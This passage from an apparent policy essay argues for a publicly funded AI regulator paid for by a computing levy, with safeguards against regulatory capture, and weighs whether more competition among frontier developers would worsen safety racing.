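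The rules also need a regulator that can understand the technology without borrowing the companies' staff. Even Anthropic, which is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). At Anthropic's recent rate of spending, a 0.1% levy on computing would raise about $40 million a year from that company alone, more than twice the budget of CAISI, the federal testing office. That would pay 100 specialists $400,000 each, roughly the salary Karpf sees in Anthropic's advertisements for entry-level jobs.

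Public money alone wouldn't prevent capture, since the FAA was a public agency too. The new agency would need enough of its own experts to repeat a developer's tests, and a waiting period before those experts could work for a company they had inspected.

### Would more competition mean more racing?

The strongest objection to this case is that developers with more competitors have more reason to neglect safety. Competition did push Boeing to rush out the MAX, but Airbus was its only serious competitor. If two companies are enough for a dangerous race, shrinking the AI industry from five developers to two might not end the race, and would leave fewer companies able to check each other.

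Many of the antimonopoly tools would not add frontier developers either. Fair access to cloud computing mainly helps product companies and existing developers, and a levy that pays for inspectors adds no competitors.

Public computing is different because it could help a new developer join the race to build frontier models. The government could limit it to safety research and smaller models. Or it could let a new developer train a frontier model on it if inspectors were present throughout, and cut off access if the developer shut them out.
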